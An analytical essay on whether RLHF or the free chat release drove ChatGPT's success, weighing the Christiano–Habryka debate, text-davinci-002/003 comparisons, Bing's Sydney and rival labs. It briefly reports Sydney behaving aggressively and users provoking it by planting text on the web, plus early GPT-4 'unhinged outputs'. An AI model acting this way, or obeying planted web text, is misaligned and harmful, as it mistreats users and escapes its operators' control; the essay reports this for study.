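Only the comparison between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 comes close to isolating the effect of RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested "real but modest" differences between them. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* (2022) gives some numbers, but the company had supplied the human feedback for the newer model, so it was not a neutral judge.

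It tested both models on classifying 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, the imitation model got 91.6% right and the RLHF model 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews. Without examples, the RLHF model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than the imitation model's, and about the same as the imitation model's with examples. The RLHF model was also much better at writing rhyming poems. It was wordier, averaging 42 words when asked for a one-sentence summary, compared with the imitation model's 23.

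So an expert who wrote good prompts had little reason to switch for this kind of task, but someone who just typed a request, as most of ChatGPT's new users did, got a much better product. On this evidence, "modest" is a fair estimate for developers but probably too low for the general public.

Tests on ordinary tasks also miss the controversial remarks that Habryka saw as the main obstacle to selling chatbots. He believed that RLHF gave companies finer control over these remarks than imitation did. The writer Gwern made the related point that a model's average accuracy doesn't show how it will behave when thousands of people try to make it misbehave. OpenAI credited RLHF with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful output, but it also used a separate filter to catch unsafe content on ChatGPT, which is one of the cruder methods that can do part of the same job.

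### The ten months before ChatGPT

OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, and there was no public craze for it. This would be evidence that RLHF wasn't enough and that the chat window made the difference, but only if customers had been using RLHF models all that time.

The premise is false, because text-davinci-002 was not an RLHF model, though many people believed it was until OpenAI published a description of its models that autumn. *Update to mysteries of mode collapse* corrects an earlier claim by the same writer that RLHF had caused the model's odd behavior. In February 2025, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* accused the company of deceiving people for most of 2022. A commenter replied that this was too strong, because OpenAI had never explicitly said the models were the same, but that a reader could easily think so and the company did little to clear it up.

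The first RLHF model in this series to reach OpenAI's customers, text-davinci-003, came out on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT. Two days is too short a time to tell how popular it would have become without ChatGPT.

### Bing's Sydney

Microsoft's Sydney chatbot, launched in February 2023, may show what happens when a company leaves out RLHF. In the discussion of *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* (2023), Gwern guessed that Sydney was a GPT-4 model that Microsoft had hurriedly trained on sample conversations, without RLHF. Habryka took Sydney as a natural test, since Microsoft had apparently used the next best alternative to RLHF. He considered the result "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it.

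Gwern later described the guess as confirmed, but other accounts conflict. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the chatbot needed more work and that Microsoft released it anyway. The journalist Charles Duhigg, who had sources at Microsoft, later wrote that the company had used RLHF before the launch. Gwern couldn't reconcile Duhigg's account with the chatbot's behavior or with the earlier reporting.

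The behavior isn't decisive, because RLHF doesn't reliably prevent it. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told Patel in May 2024 that OpenAI's first instruction-following versions of GPT-4 sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs". He said OpenAI had made those versions with all the methods of its main reinforcement learning project.

Even if Microsoft skipped RLHF, Sydney and ChatGPT differed in other ways. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft shares the secret sauce behind its Prometheus model* (2023), Bing combined live search results with a model much more powerful than the one behind ChatGPT. Users could provoke Sydney by putting text on the web for it to find, which they couldn't do with ChatGPT. Another participant in the debate with Habryka thought Microsoft had simply done the imitation training badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, but text-davinci-002 and Google's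 chatbot LaMDA didn't, though their developers hadn't used RLHF either.

Microsoft's changes to Bing support both sides. The company limited the length of conversations, the kind of crude fix Christiano had in mind. On 1 March, a member of the Bing team wrote that the latest changes included "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", as Habryka had predicted.

### The chat window and the free release

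Christiano gave more weight to how OpenAI presented ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained the model to talk directly to the public, whereas its earlier models were for developers, and had made it very easy to try. People then found out how far language models had come since GPT-3.

People at OpenAI have described the technical step as small. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told the investment firm a16z that ChatGPT and the models for developers were "fundamentally the same technology", and that RLHF was perhaps a small difference between them. Her recollection is imprecise, because text-davinci-003 had RLHF too. But it supports Christiano's view that the form of the product mattered more than the technical step.

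Schulman told Patel that someone could have come "decently close" to ChatGPT by putting a chat window on OpenAI's earlier RLHF model, although that model was worse at getting facts right and recognising what it didn't know. In his account, part of the chat format's benefit came through RLHF itself. People rating answers to InstructGPT-style prompts had to decide what counted as a helpful way to complete a text, which is vague, whereas they had a much clearer idea of how a helpful robot should talk.

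Schulman also thought that, without reinforcement learning, a single round of training on human-written answers wouldn't have been enough, because a model has trouble matching text it would never have written. But he thought several rounds in which people corrected the model's own answers could have got "pretty close", though this would have been "non-trivial" and a bit more like reinforcement learning. Schulman knew the system well, so his view gives Christiano considerable support, but the substitute would also have needed human judgments and repeated effort.

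Willison (2023) quotes a report that some OpenAI staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it had a million users within five days. When OpenAI's own staff were wrong by a factor of ten, it is not surprising that outsiders had disagreed about whether RLHF would sell.

Anthropic's RLHF-trained assistant did not set off a rush while it was unreleased, so RLHF could not cause one by itself. But this is not evidence that a free chatbot would have done equally well without RLHF.

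RLHF and the free release may each have been necessary for most of the effect. Suppose the two together brought in $10 billion, and either one alone would have brought in $1 billion. Taking away either one then loses $9 billion, so both RLHF and the release can correctly be blamed for 90% of the effect. Habryka's "at least half" is therefore compatible with Christiano's emphasis on the release, but not with Christiano's claim that imitation would have worked about as well as RLHF.

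### Whether others would have done it anyway

Habryka thought no one else had been about to build something like ChatGPT. He said a year and a half had passed since GPT-3 (it was actually nearly two and a half years) without any capabilities-focused lab setting up its own RLHF training. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and Christiano thought he would have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

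DeepMind had also recently introduced an RLHF chatbot, Sparrow (The Decoder, *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, 2022). This makes it more likely that a rival would have produced something like ChatGPT fairly soon. But Sparrow isn't independent evidence either, because DeepMind had worked with OpenAI on the original 2017 paper, and Irving had moved to DeepMind after starting OpenAI's language work.

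Settling the question would take a laboratory that had developed RLHF for language models by 2022 with no connection to the safety researchers. None of the examples in the debate qualifies, which favours Habryka on who did the early work, but not necessarily on how long the delay would have been. Google had already built chatbots without RLHF. Schulman described them to Patel as good at playing characters for fun but not much use for practical work, so Google still lacked the part of the product that made ChatGPT useful to programmers.

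### What developers have learned since

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 2*, from a more recent course on training language models, says that many specialised models have had a strong impact with imitation training alone. As few as 1,000 to 10,000 good examples can be enough for one subject. Developers can also use millions, often with large further gains, and the lecture cites work from 2025 that did so. It recommends seeing how far imitation can go before trying anything else.

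Imitation also produces much of the behaviour people recognise as a chatbot's. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, a model learns to answer in a question-and-answer format at this stage. Reinforcement learning is therefore not needed to stop a base model from replying to a question with more questions.

This makes Christiano's claim about a ChatGPT without RLHF more plausible than it seemed to Habryka, but doesn't establish it. A specialised model has a narrow job and often a cooperative user, whereas ChatGPT had to deal with every subject and with people who were trying to embarrass it. Habryka thought RLHF helped most with those people.

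Developers today can also get existing chatbots to write the training examples, an option OpenAI lacked in 2022. Huang and colleagues did this in their safety experiments, using text from a DeepSeek model. A new model trained on such examples can learn by imitation some of what an older one learned through reinforcement learning. In 2022, people would have had to write and correct most of the examples over several rounds, and nobody knows how many months that would have taken.
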